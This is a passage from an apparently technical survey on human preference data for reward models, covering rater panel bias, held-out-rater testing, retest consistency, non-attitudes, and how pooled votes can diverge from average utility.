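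A shared taste changes which responses score higher. In the length example, the average rate among 40 randomly drawn raters typically differs from the population's by 1.7 percentage points. If a panel favours length by that much more than the population, more labels from it will only measure the panel's preference more precisely, and the reward model will learn 61.7% instead of 60%. Another 40 people might err in the other direction, and 4,000 people would typically err by only 0.2 points. But if the hiring test and instructions they all share favour length, adding people does not help.

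Training the language model then magnifies the difference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out the effect for an ideal optimiser. If a bias adds Δr to the score gap between two responses, it multiplies the odds of producing the favoured one by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty on moving away from the starting model. Moving from 60% to 61.7% adds about 0.07 to the score gap. With λ at 0.1, an illustrative value, this roughly doubles the odds of the longer response. The panel's slight excess preference for length could therefore become noticeable in the finished model's responses.

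Flipped labels shrink every score gap, which has much the same effect as a stronger penalty, so lowering the penalty weight λ would partly make up for them. But it would make a biased preference worse. A developer who treats all disagreement as noise and optimises harder to overcome it may therefore strengthen the panel's biases.

### Testing on raters the model has not learned from

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training data. If the same raters judged both sets, the test can overstate how well the model predicts other people's choices. For example, if a panel chooses the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the public does so only 45% of the time, a reward model trained on the panel's labels learns to favour the longer answer. On such pairs, it would score 60% when tested against the panel's labels but 45% against the public's.

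The model may also learn individual raters' tastes if its inputs identify the rater. Raters in PRISM, Community Alignment and Arena write their own prompts. If one rater always asks about gardening and dislikes bullet points, the model can learn to score bullet points lower on gardening prompts, which helps it predict that rater's test pairs but few others.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019), which used raters from Scale AI, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters whose labels trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process.

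In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models do worse on examples from raters left out of training. Using three datasets of language-understanding questions, they trained models on most raters' examples, tested them on the remaining raters' examples, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, where 84 people had written 5,457 questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random splits for all five groups of left-out raters. On the other two datasets, it was lower in about half of the tests.

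Geva and colleagues tested whether a drop in accuracy could be explained by the left-out raters writing harder questions. They moved 10% to 30% of a prolific rater's examples into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that rater's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so the models had lacked training examples of that person's way of writing, and the questions were not hard in themselves. On MNLI, the largest dataset, accuracy barely changed.

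These raters wrote the text that the models had to interpret, whereas preference raters usually judge text written by AI models. Habits of phrasing therefore matter less in preference data, so accuracy should drop less on new raters. In InstructGPT's 2022 five-group test, accuracy was 2.8 points lower for the raters left out of training, an eighth of the model's margin over chance. Ouyang and colleagues had already kept each customer's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data, but their ordinary split did not separate raters in the same way.

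In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) improved predictions almost as much for raters left out of training as for raters included in it. They modeled each rater's reward function as a part common to everyone plus an individual deviation, and fitted the model to 200 Community Alignment raters with a median of 225 comparisons each. The common part alone improved on an existing reward model by 3.0 percentage points. In a separate run that left 60 raters out of training, it improved predictions for those 60 by 2.9 points. Removing the individual deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

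A method that cannot detect individual tastes would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on artificial raters with known tastes. In that test, a rater's own reward function scored 40 points higher than another rater's. They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong individual tastes in data of this kind, though it may miss tastes that are weak or take a different form.

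Raj's reward model was trained on choices from 1,113 people in PRISM and correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others. Without a matching test on new comparisons from the training raters, this result can't show whether the model is less accurate for unseen raters. It is still a better guide to the model's accuracy on new raters than a test that mixes the two groups.

### What a small gap leaves open

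If models predict strangers nearly as well as the people they learned from, a few dozen raters are largely enough for overall accuracy, and thousands more would probably add little. Most comparisons depend on qualities that nearly everyone recognises, so the effective sample size for those comparisons is high in any design.

A reward model can score well overall, though, while ignoring most of what makes users different. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict choices based on one user's stated needs. Models given no information about the user were still right 70–75% of the time, because personal wishes overlap with general ones such as clarity. A model given the user's criteria was right about 98% of the time.

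Small average gains can also come from real differences between raters on a few features. Movva and colleagues used the same dataset as Eldagla and colleagues and personalised only the preference for paragraphs or lists. With 16 conversations from each rater, this improved predictions of that rater's other choices by 1.1% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. The improvement is modest because the feature decides only some comparisons, but nearly a fifth of raters had the minority preference. A language model trained on the pooled scores will tend to use the majority's preferred format in the large share of its answers where the choice arises.

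The most serious limitation is that Eldagla and colleagues' unseen raters, like InstructGPT's left-out groups, came from the same collection as the raters in training. If a hiring test selects people who like thorough answers, both groups will share that taste, and the gap between them will stay small however far both are from the public. OpenAI's second group, which was unscreened but came from the same vendors, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. This is somewhat stronger evidence, although the group was comparing finished models that differed greatly in quality.

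A more demanding test would leave out an entire source of raters, for example by training on one vendor's panel and testing on people recruited elsewhere. It would also include separate results for pairs of similar quality that differ in length or format, since a panel's taste influences judgments of those pairs most.

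## How often the same rater gives the same answer again

A rater who chooses one response over another may have a lasting preference, or may be nearly indifferent and choose by chance. Retest agreement is the share of repeated comparisons on which a rater gives the same answer. It limits how well any model can predict single labels. A developer who also knows how often different raters disagree can work out how much of that disagreement reflects lasting differences between them rather than chance.

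### Seventy-five comparisons after three days

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. They rated each pair on a scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The ten who returned after three days preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 pairs (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where their first rating was "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where it was "slightly better".

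Random answers would match half the time, so the slight preferences look only a little more consistent than chance. But the sample is small, and the 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a margin of error of about 22 points, or more if the ten people differ in how consistent they are. The direction of the difference does fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts that a larger gap between two scores should produce more consistent choices.

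Because of this result, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of their 821 judgements. These labels are cleaner, but the model's accuracy on them is weak evidence of how accurate it is on the closer comparisons, which made up most of the data.

### The highest accuracy a model can reach

Suppose a rater chooses response A with a fixed probability p each time, and the second choice does not depend on the first. The two answers match if both are A or both are B, so

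retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8 (or 0.2, if the rater leans towards B). A perfect predictor would always name the response the rater leans towards, but it would match a single label only 80% of the time, because the rater picks the other response the remaining 20%.

This ceiling is higher than the retest agreement because both of a rater's answers are noisy, which makes the second a poor predictor of the first. People repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time, which corresponds to a p of about 0.85. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, so it had covered only roughly two thirds of the distance from chance to the ceiling, even though its accuracy was close to the retest agreement.

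One assumption behind the 80% figure is that p is equally far from one half for every comparison. If raters were instead certain about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64%, they would repeat their answers on all of the first group and half of the second, again giving 68% agreement. But a perfect predictor would then be right only 68% of the time. Other mixtures give ceilings between 68% and 80%, so 80% is the highest ceiling that this retest agreement allows.

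The formula also assumes two possible answers. Each of the 75 first answers favoured one of the two responses, but the second answer could be "about the same", which counted as a change. If ties made up 18% of the second answers, as they did in the dataset as a whole, then 83% of the rest favoured the same response as before, and p would be about 0.9. There is also sampling error. If the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, the true agreement could plausibly be between 57% and 79%, for which the formula gives p between 0.69 and 0.88.

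A developer can raise the ceiling on a reward model's test accuracy by asking the rater to judge each comparison more than once. If a rater gives their usual answer with probability p = 0.8, the majority of three independent answers matches that usual answer about 90% of the time. Testing a reward model against these majorities measures what it has learned more fairly, but costs three times as much per test item.

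All these ceilings apply to a model that receives the rater's identity. Suppose half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose B 80% of the time. A model that scores responses separately for each rater can be right 80% of the time, while one that gives everyone the same scores can be right only 50% of the time. Low accuracy may mean that raters contradict themselves, that they disagree with each other, or that the model is bad. This makes the 72% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model hard to interpret.

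### Two weeks apart, on other kinds of task

Researchers rarely ask raters to judge the same item more than once. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported doing so. Over half of these concerned machine translation. Fifteen gave too little information to determine the time between ratings, and in most of the others raters judged the item again within the same session, when they may remember their earlier answer.

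In an experiment published in its final form in 2025, sixteen people recruited through Prolific labeled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labeled the same texts again two weeks later. None of the tasks involved choosing between chatbot responses.

| Task | Possible labels | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
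| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this phrase refer to something? | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | | 66.7% | 74.2% |

On average, people changed their answers on about a quarter of the texts. Individual agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so the average was not due to a few careless raters. An earlier study of hate speech, also led by Abercrombie, had found 74.5% agreement over a similar interval. The 2025 figures probably overstate how often people change their answers on ordinary texts, because the researchers picked texts that earlier raters had disagreed about. The figures could also understate it, because 14 of the 30 people who started did not finish both rounds, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

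Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to explain disagreement by comparing how often raters agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves. If raters disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two researchers read the texts and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, and their final labels did not predict either kind of agreement. The experiment also did not support the common belief that social questions are more subjective than linguistic ones. The largest gap between self-agreement and agreement with others, 14 points, was on a linguistic question, whether one sentence follows from another.

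Raters also tend to be less consistent after a longer interval. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two older studies that found this, one with intervals from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. This may be partly because raters forget their earlier answers, but a longer interval also gives them time to change, for example through practice. To study such changes, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares each rater's labels for the same texts before and after a period of work.

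People can be almost perfectly consistent when rules determine the answer. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labeled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which repeat the same formulas. When identical wording came up again weeks or months later, the expert, who had no record of the earlier decisions, gave words the same part of speech 99.3% of the time.

Interpretation is much less repeatable, even for an expert. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The reader did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the boundaries between segments scored 0.47 to 0.73 and the functions only 0.17 to 0.29. The reader had also designed the seven categories,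 so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low scores. In two of the myths, the reader often assigned much the same sequence of functions but started it one step earlier or later. Random slips would not produce such orderly changes of interpretation.

Raters can be attentive and still change their answers on matters of judgement. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two AI responses were and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. They repeated their exact score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases. When the two responses were identical, which anyone paying attention would notice, the same raters gave the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgements. Choosing the better of two competent responses is closer to the harder task of scoring overall similarity than to recognising identical responses.

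### Ratings revised after acting on an answer

Some changed answers are better than the originals. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away, then again when an email arrives on the same topic, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, 44 hours apart on average.

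Trust ratings changed for 40 of the 71 conversations, falling in 32 and rising in 8. Relevance ratings changed for 54, falling in 36 and rising in 18. Of the five qualities the researchers tested, only trust showed a statistically significant average shift, but a p-value of 0.045 from eight people is weak evidence.

The interviews help explain why some ratings changed. One participant had confidently repeated the chatbot's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then lowered the rating because one of them said the policy no longer existed. A retest formula that treats every change as inconsistency would count this response to new information as noise. Another participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical of the chatbot's flattery, so some of the fall in trust may be an effect of taking part.

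The extension matches emails to conversations by topic and shared words, so a follow-up rating does not prove that the person had acted on the advice. Paid raters who judge other people's prompts rarely learn how the advice turned out, so they have less reason to revise their answers. The problem is more serious for developers who collect ratings from their own users, because those users usually rate the advice at once and find out later how it turned out.

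### Answers with no preference behind them

Raters must give an answer even when they have no preference between two responses. Survey researchers have worried about such answers since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions at different times were only weakly related. They call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no opinion but replies anyway, out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. Psychologists describe a milder version, constructed preferences, which people form when they are asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. The same person may prefer one response when thinking first about accuracy and the other when thinking first about tone.

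Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that both are common in human feedback, especially on questions about values. They looked for them in PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets use a scale of about 100 points. The researchers used a program to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median rate for individual raters was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

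These rates depend heavily on which pairs count as repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. A broader count of PRISM pairs in an appendix, using the same similarity threshold, gives 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. PRISM participants scored several models' responses to the same prompt, so matching pairs by prompt alone would count many pairs with different responses as repeats.

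PluriHarms contains no exact repeats. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs the two prompts differ in how harmful they are. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks more broadly about pupils' personal details. The researchers expected raters to score the second higher, and they did, by 22.7 points on average, but a 15-point rule counts a difference of that size as inconsistent. For the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

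The inconsistency rate also depends on the 15-point threshold, which the researchers chose because it is close to one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's paired scores. When they instead required a difference of two standard deviations, calculated separately for each rater, the rate in a broader set of pairs fell from 54% to 21% for PRISM and from 37% to 15% for PluriHarms. They found some inconsistency under every rule they tried, but the amount varied with the rule.

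To explain the inconsistencies, the researchers sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical into four types.

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater weighs different considerations each time | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
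| Measurement artifact: the rater misread the task or was not paying attention | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers left out cases where people gave similar scores twice, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. They also sorted the inconsistent answers by their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could care about a greeting, so they classed all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But PRISM participants saw several models' replies together at the start of a conversation, so the scores may have differed because the same greeting was the best reply on one screen and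 the worst on another.

The distinction still matters because each type has to be handled differently. A developer can leave out non-attitudes, and can prevent artifacts by fixing a confusing interface or removing careless raters. Constructed preferences are harder. Someone who picks response A in three situations out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable. The Bradley–Terry formula handles them easily. But if the choice depends on wording or on the order of the responses, the reward model will learn to reward the wording or the order.

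### Consistent raters and harsher ratings

The study's most widely applicable claim is that removing inconsistent raters changes the results. This claim is based on a different measure, which involves no repeated items. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation within random groups of prompts. A low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

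Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the rest, and a rater's ratio correlated with their average harm score at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so their errors do not cancel out. But a high ratio can also come from careful reading. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking will look inconsistent within the theme, while one who scores everything about privacy near 100 will look both consistent and strict. The measure can't separate raters who make fine distinctions from those who answer haphazardly.

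The researchers also report that filtering out high-inconsistency raters reverses the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and only the sum of the two counts, 28, comes close to 18.6%. Either way, the filter removes half of the raters, far more than a few unreliable people.

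The result is still a reason to be cautious about dismissing raters for inconsistency, because the remaining panel may be stricter than the original one, and the data don't show which is closer to the population's view. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and personality barely predicted a rater's ratio, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

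Individual retest scores are also imprecise. The study recommends at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater and suggests that agreement near 50% is a sign of non-attitudes. A rater whose true retest agreement is 68% has about a 7% chance of scoring 50% or lower on 20 repeated items. In a panel of 300 such raters, about 20 would appear to be guessing.

### How much of the disagreement lasts

Retests are more informative about a group of raters than about one person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a developer can measure lasting disagreement by comparing how often different raters differ on an item against how often the same rater gives a different answer when asked again.

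Take one item, and let p be a given rater's probability of choosing response A. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, so that the rater's average score is m = 2p − 1. If the rater judges the item twice, the chance that the answers differ is

2p(1 − p) = (1 − m²)/2.

Averaged over the population, this gives the rate at which raters disagree with themselves:

D(same) = (1 − average of m²)/2.

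For two different raters, chosen at random, the two scores are unrelated, so only the population's average score matters:

D(different) = (1 − (average of m)²)/2.

Subtracting one from the other leaves half of the difference between the average of m² and the square of the average of m. That difference is the variance of m across raters, which is the lasting disagreement V. Therefore

D(different) − D(same) = V/2.

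V is four times as large with scores of +1 and −1 as with scores of 1 and 0, so the value of 0.012 assumed for the ten-week project would become 0.048. V here applies to a single item, so it includes a rater's firm reaction to that particular pair as well as any general preference, such as one for longer answers.

Suppose a population is evenly split on an item, so that two different raters disagree half the time, and raters disagree with themselves 32% of the time, as in the three-day retest. Then V/2 is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18, and V is 0.36. On an evenly split item, V can range from 0, if all raters have the same tendency, to 1, if each rater always gives the same answer. V would be 0.36 if half the raters chose A 80% of the time and the other half chose B 80% of the time. It would also be 0.36 if 36% of raters had firm preferences, divided equally between A and B, and the rest chose between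 A and B with equal probability.

The 0.50 in this example is an assumption, because participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* each judged answers to their own queries and no two people saw the same item. The estimate of V would also be rough with only 75 repeats. Even if the 0.50 were exact, the 95% range would be about 0.15 to 0.57. A thousand repeats would narrow it to about 0.30 to 0.42.

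In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, different raters disagreed on 31.7% of texts in the two-label task on offensive language, and raters disagreed with themselves on 25.6%, so V is about 0.12. In the other two-label task, on phrases that may or may not refer to something, V is about 0.09. In both tasks, self-disagreement was about four fifths as frequent as disagreement between raters, so most of the apparent differences of opinion between people would have appeared if one person had answered twice. These averages cover only 16 people and texts chosen for being contentious, but they suggest that a developer who personalised a model to every observed disagreement would mostly be fitting noise.

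The calculation of V for a single item squares the average score, and when that average is based on few labels, its square tends to be too large. Saravanan and colleagues show that this lowers the estimate of V by an average of (1 − μ²)/n, where μ is the true average score and n is the number of labels used to estimate it. For an evenly split item with ten labels, the estimate would be 0.10 too low on average. They provide a correction, and collecting more single labels also reduces the error.

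### A divided population and an undecided one

If each person gives one anonymous label, the developer sees only the share of people who choose A. Quite different populations can produce an even split.

| Population | Choose A when asked once | Contradict themselves when asked twice | V | Choose "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
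| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and all click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

The first column of figures is the same in every row, however many people the developer asks. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no method of analysis can get around this limit of the data. If two populations produce the same share of A, any test based on single anonymous labels will give the wrong answer at least half the time for one of them. An uneven split barely narrows the range of V, which could still be anything from 0 to 0.96 when 60% choose A.

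A language-model developer would want to treat these populations differently. If users are split into two firm camps, it may be best to give each user the kind of answer they prefer, since any single answer will disappoint half of them. If everyone wavers, either answer will do, and personalisation would waste effort. If nobody has a preference, the comparison should probably not affect the reward model.

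Asking the same people twice separates firm camps from people who waver and people who have no preference, but it does not separate the last two groups from each other. Adding a "no preference" option does. People use such an option when they have it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgements were "about the same". The option alone would not distinguish firm camps from people who waver, so a developer who wants to tell all three groups apart needs both repeats and the option.

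A fresh-rater design can include the "no preference" option as easily as a panel can, but it makes repeating items harder. A developer could show a rater the same item twice in one visit, though the rater would have only a few minutes to forget it.

### Remembered answers and changed minds

The formula for V assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's stable tendency. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method on artificial data that met this assumption. A real rater's two answers can be more alike or less alike than the formula assumes.

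Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which inflates the estimate of V. In the evenly split example, suppose a quarter of second answers are copied from memory. Self-disagreement falls from 32% to 24%, and the estimate of V rises from 0.36 to 0.52. The developer would think raters are more firmly divided than they are. Repeating an item within one session also inflates the estimate, even if nobody remembers the item, because the session effect is the same both times and is mistaken for a lasting taste.

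Real changes of mind make the estimate of V too low. Suppose no rater remembers their earlier answers, but 10% switch sides between sessions, in equal numbers from each camp. Self-disagreement rises from 32% to 35.6%, and the estimate of V falls to 0.29. The calculation counts some of the change as wavering, even though each rater had a real leaning in both sessions.

A longer interval gives raters more time to forget their first answers, but also more time to change their opinions, so no interval avoids both problems. A developer can roughly estimate both effects by repeating different items at different intervals, say after a day, a week and a month. If agreement drops sharply at first and then levels off, fading memory is the likelier cause of the early drop, while a steady decline over months suggests that opinions are changing. The interval also affects what V means. Disagreement that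 lasts three days may not last a year, and a developer who plans to personalise a model for a year needs to know whether it does.

The order of the responses can also distort the result. A rater who always clicks on the left appears perfectly consistent if the responses keep their positions, and perfectly inconsistent if they swap. Swapping the responses on half of the repeats reveals this habit.

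The two rates should also come from the same people. If D(different) comes from the whole panel and D(same) only from those who returned for a retest, and careful raters are more likely to return, then V will be too large.

Even an accurate value of V does not show why people differ. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another supportive. Each will give the same answers every time, so their disagreement counts fully towards V, although they might agree if the instructions were clearer. More repeats will not reveal this, so the developer would have to ask the raters how they understood the question.

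## What many answers from one rater reveal about individual preferences

A developer can ask one rater to judge the same comparison twenty times or twenty different comparisons once each. Repeating a comparison, with gaps long enough for the rater to forget it, measures how consistently that person prefers response A to response B, but does little to predict their choice on any other prompt. With different comparisons, each result is uncertain because any single answer may be a slip. But if the rater picks the shorter response in 17 of the 20, the developer has evidence of a preference for shorter responses that helps predict the rater's choices on new prompts.

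Personalising a model mostly requires many different comparisons. Giving a rater the same comparison again is relevant to the more basic question of whether the response that wins the most votes is also better for people on average.

### Vote share and average utility

Suppose each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and votes by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 4. Suppose also that most people mildly prefer A and a minority strongly prefers B.

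| Group | Share of people | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of voting for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild supporters of A | 70% | 0.4 | 83.2% |
| Strong supporters of B | 30% | −1.0 | 1.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.02 | 58.8% |

A wins about 59% of the votes, but its average utility is 0.02 lower than B's (0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.02). The rankings differ because the sigmoid flattens out. B's supporters care two and a half times as much as A's supporters, but they vote for their favourite only slightly more reliably, 98% of the time compared with 83% for A's supporters. A reward model fitted to these votes would put A ahead by the equivalent of 0.09 in utility, and collecting more votes would only make the developer more confident in this incorrect ranking.

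Pooled votes can also favour a compromise that nobody wants much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally large groups who judge summaries. The first group gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium summaries win slightly more than half of their comparisons, so training on the pooled votes favours them.

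Maximizing average utility is only one possible goal. It lets one person's strong preference outweigh several people's mild ones, and it assumes that utilities are comparable between people. Aiyer and Shao adopt this goal without arguing for it, and Shirali and colleagues describe the choice as a social and policy question. A developer who only wants to please the majority can use the vote share and ignore the problem.

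### Why more voters do not help

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proved that no method can reliably find the response with the highest average utility if each person gives only one answer, however many people take part. The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie.

In one example, β = 4 and there are many possible responses. About 9.4% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 90.6% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.05. The special response then has an average utility of 0.094, about twice the 0.045 of any other. But when it is compared with another response, the minority choose it 98% of the time and the majority 45% of the time, so it gets exactly half the votes. Comparisons between two ordinary responses also split evenly. The data look the same whichever response is special,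 so a developer can't use them to identify it.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a method achieves. With one answer per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a ratio below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.07 for β = 4. The bound grows with β because people who nearly always vote for their favourite reveal little about how much they care. Standard RLHF has a higher worst-case ratio than this, and the ratio can grow exponentially with β when the developer also limits how far the model may move from its starting point.

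A second answer from each person, about a different pair, can break the tie. Someone who chooses the special response over B probably belongs to the devoted minority and will probably choose it over C too. If a person's two answers are independent given their utilities, the special response wins both comparisons 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary response. Standard RLHF can't use this information because it pools the labels without regard to who gave them. Gölz and colleagues show that the same bound applies to RLHF and a wide range of other voting rules, however many answers each person gives. Extra answers therefore help only if the developer records who gave them and chooses a method that uses that information.

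### How many repeats are enough

Aiyer and Shao studied how many times each person must answer the same comparison for the answers from a large enough group to show which response has the higher average utility. Their methods use each person's answers to estimate the difference in utility between the two responses for that person, then average the estimates. Averaging across people cancels random errors but doesn't remove bias introduced when converting answers into estimates.

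The obvious way to convert a rater's repeated answers into a utility difference is to choose the value between −1 and 1 that best explains them. Limiting the estimate to this range creates a bias, because a rater whose true difference is 1 may get an estimate below 1 but never one above it. The bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats. If Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the developer needs to detect, the number of repeats needed grows as 1/Δ², so halving Δ requires four times as many.

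Another conversion works much better. If a rater chooses A in W of d answers, the estimate is

(1/β) × (H_W − H_(d−W)), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats needed is on the order of log(1/Δ), and halving the gap Δ adds only a fixed number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth. With too few repeats, two populations can produce the same pattern of answers even though their average preferences point in opposite directions.

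The number of repeats needed can still be large even though it grows only logarithmically, because the constant depends on β. In the 70–30 example, the average of these estimates wrongly favours A until each person has answered about 49 times. With five answers, the highest possible estimate is 0.57, so the estimates for B's supporters, whose true difference is 1.0, are always too low. With a conversion designed for β = 4, about seven answers per person could be enough to identify the right winner, but the individual estimates would be noisier and more people would be needed.

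Aiyer and Shao reduce the average number of answers per person by drawing the number of repeats at random for each person, so most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times. Later answers in long runs are rare, so the calculation gives them extra weight. The expected number of answers per person stays constant however small Δ is, and it ranged from 1 to 2.24 in one set of simulations. The maximum for any one person still grows with log(1/Δ), and the number of people needed still grows with 1/Δ².

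### Human repeats are not independent draws

These repetition budgets are based on the assumption that a rater's answers are independent, with the same probability of choosing A each time. Gölz and colleagues allow for the opposite extreme, in which a rater always gives the same answer to the same pair. If everyone in the 70–30 example did this, 59% of people would look as if they always prefer A and 41% as if they always prefer B. B is actually ahead by 0.02, but Aiyer and Shao's better conversion would put A ahead by 0.04 after one answer and by 0.20 after 49, so the repeats would make the estimate worse.

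Spacing seven repeats three weeks apart to limit this effect would take more than four months, long enough for some raters to change their minds. The budgets are therefore better treated as a minimum than as a recruitment plan.

The theory also assumes that the developer knows β and that it is the same for everyone. Suppose B's supporters in the example prefer B by only 0.4 but read more carefully than other people, so that their β is 10. They would still choose B 98% of the time, and every pattern of repeated answers would be just as likely as before, but average utility would now be 0.16 higher for A. Repeated answers therefore can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one held by a more consistent rater. A developer who cares about intensity needs another measure, such as asking how much better a response is or what people would pay for it.

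### Two labels from the same person

A developer may want to know only how much preferences vary, not each person's utility. Most practical methods cannot learn even this from anonymous labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of people's reward differences without information about the raters. M-estimators are the broad class of methods that choose the values minimising a total penalty over the data, as reward-model training does, and an estimate is consistent if its error disappears as the data grow.

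Two labels linked to the same person are enough to get round this result. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how often one person will choose a given response in each of two comparisons. They then apply it to a comparison paired with itself. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, the model estimates two averages across people:

- J₁, the average of p², which is how often a person would choose A both times
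- J₂, the average of p(1 − p), which is how often a person would choose A and then B.

The sum J₁ + J₂ is the average of p, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of p across people. This variance equals V/4, where V is the lasting disagreement that the retest method measures. Dividing this variance by the square of the sigmoid's slope at the average reward difference gives, approximately, a variance of rewards.

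The labels linked to each rater can come from different prompts, so nobody has to judge the same comparison twice. A fresh-rater design can supply these labels if each person gives at least two and the released data includes rater identifiers. However, the prediction model may never have been trained on a comparison paired with itself, so the estimate depends on how well the model generalises to that case.

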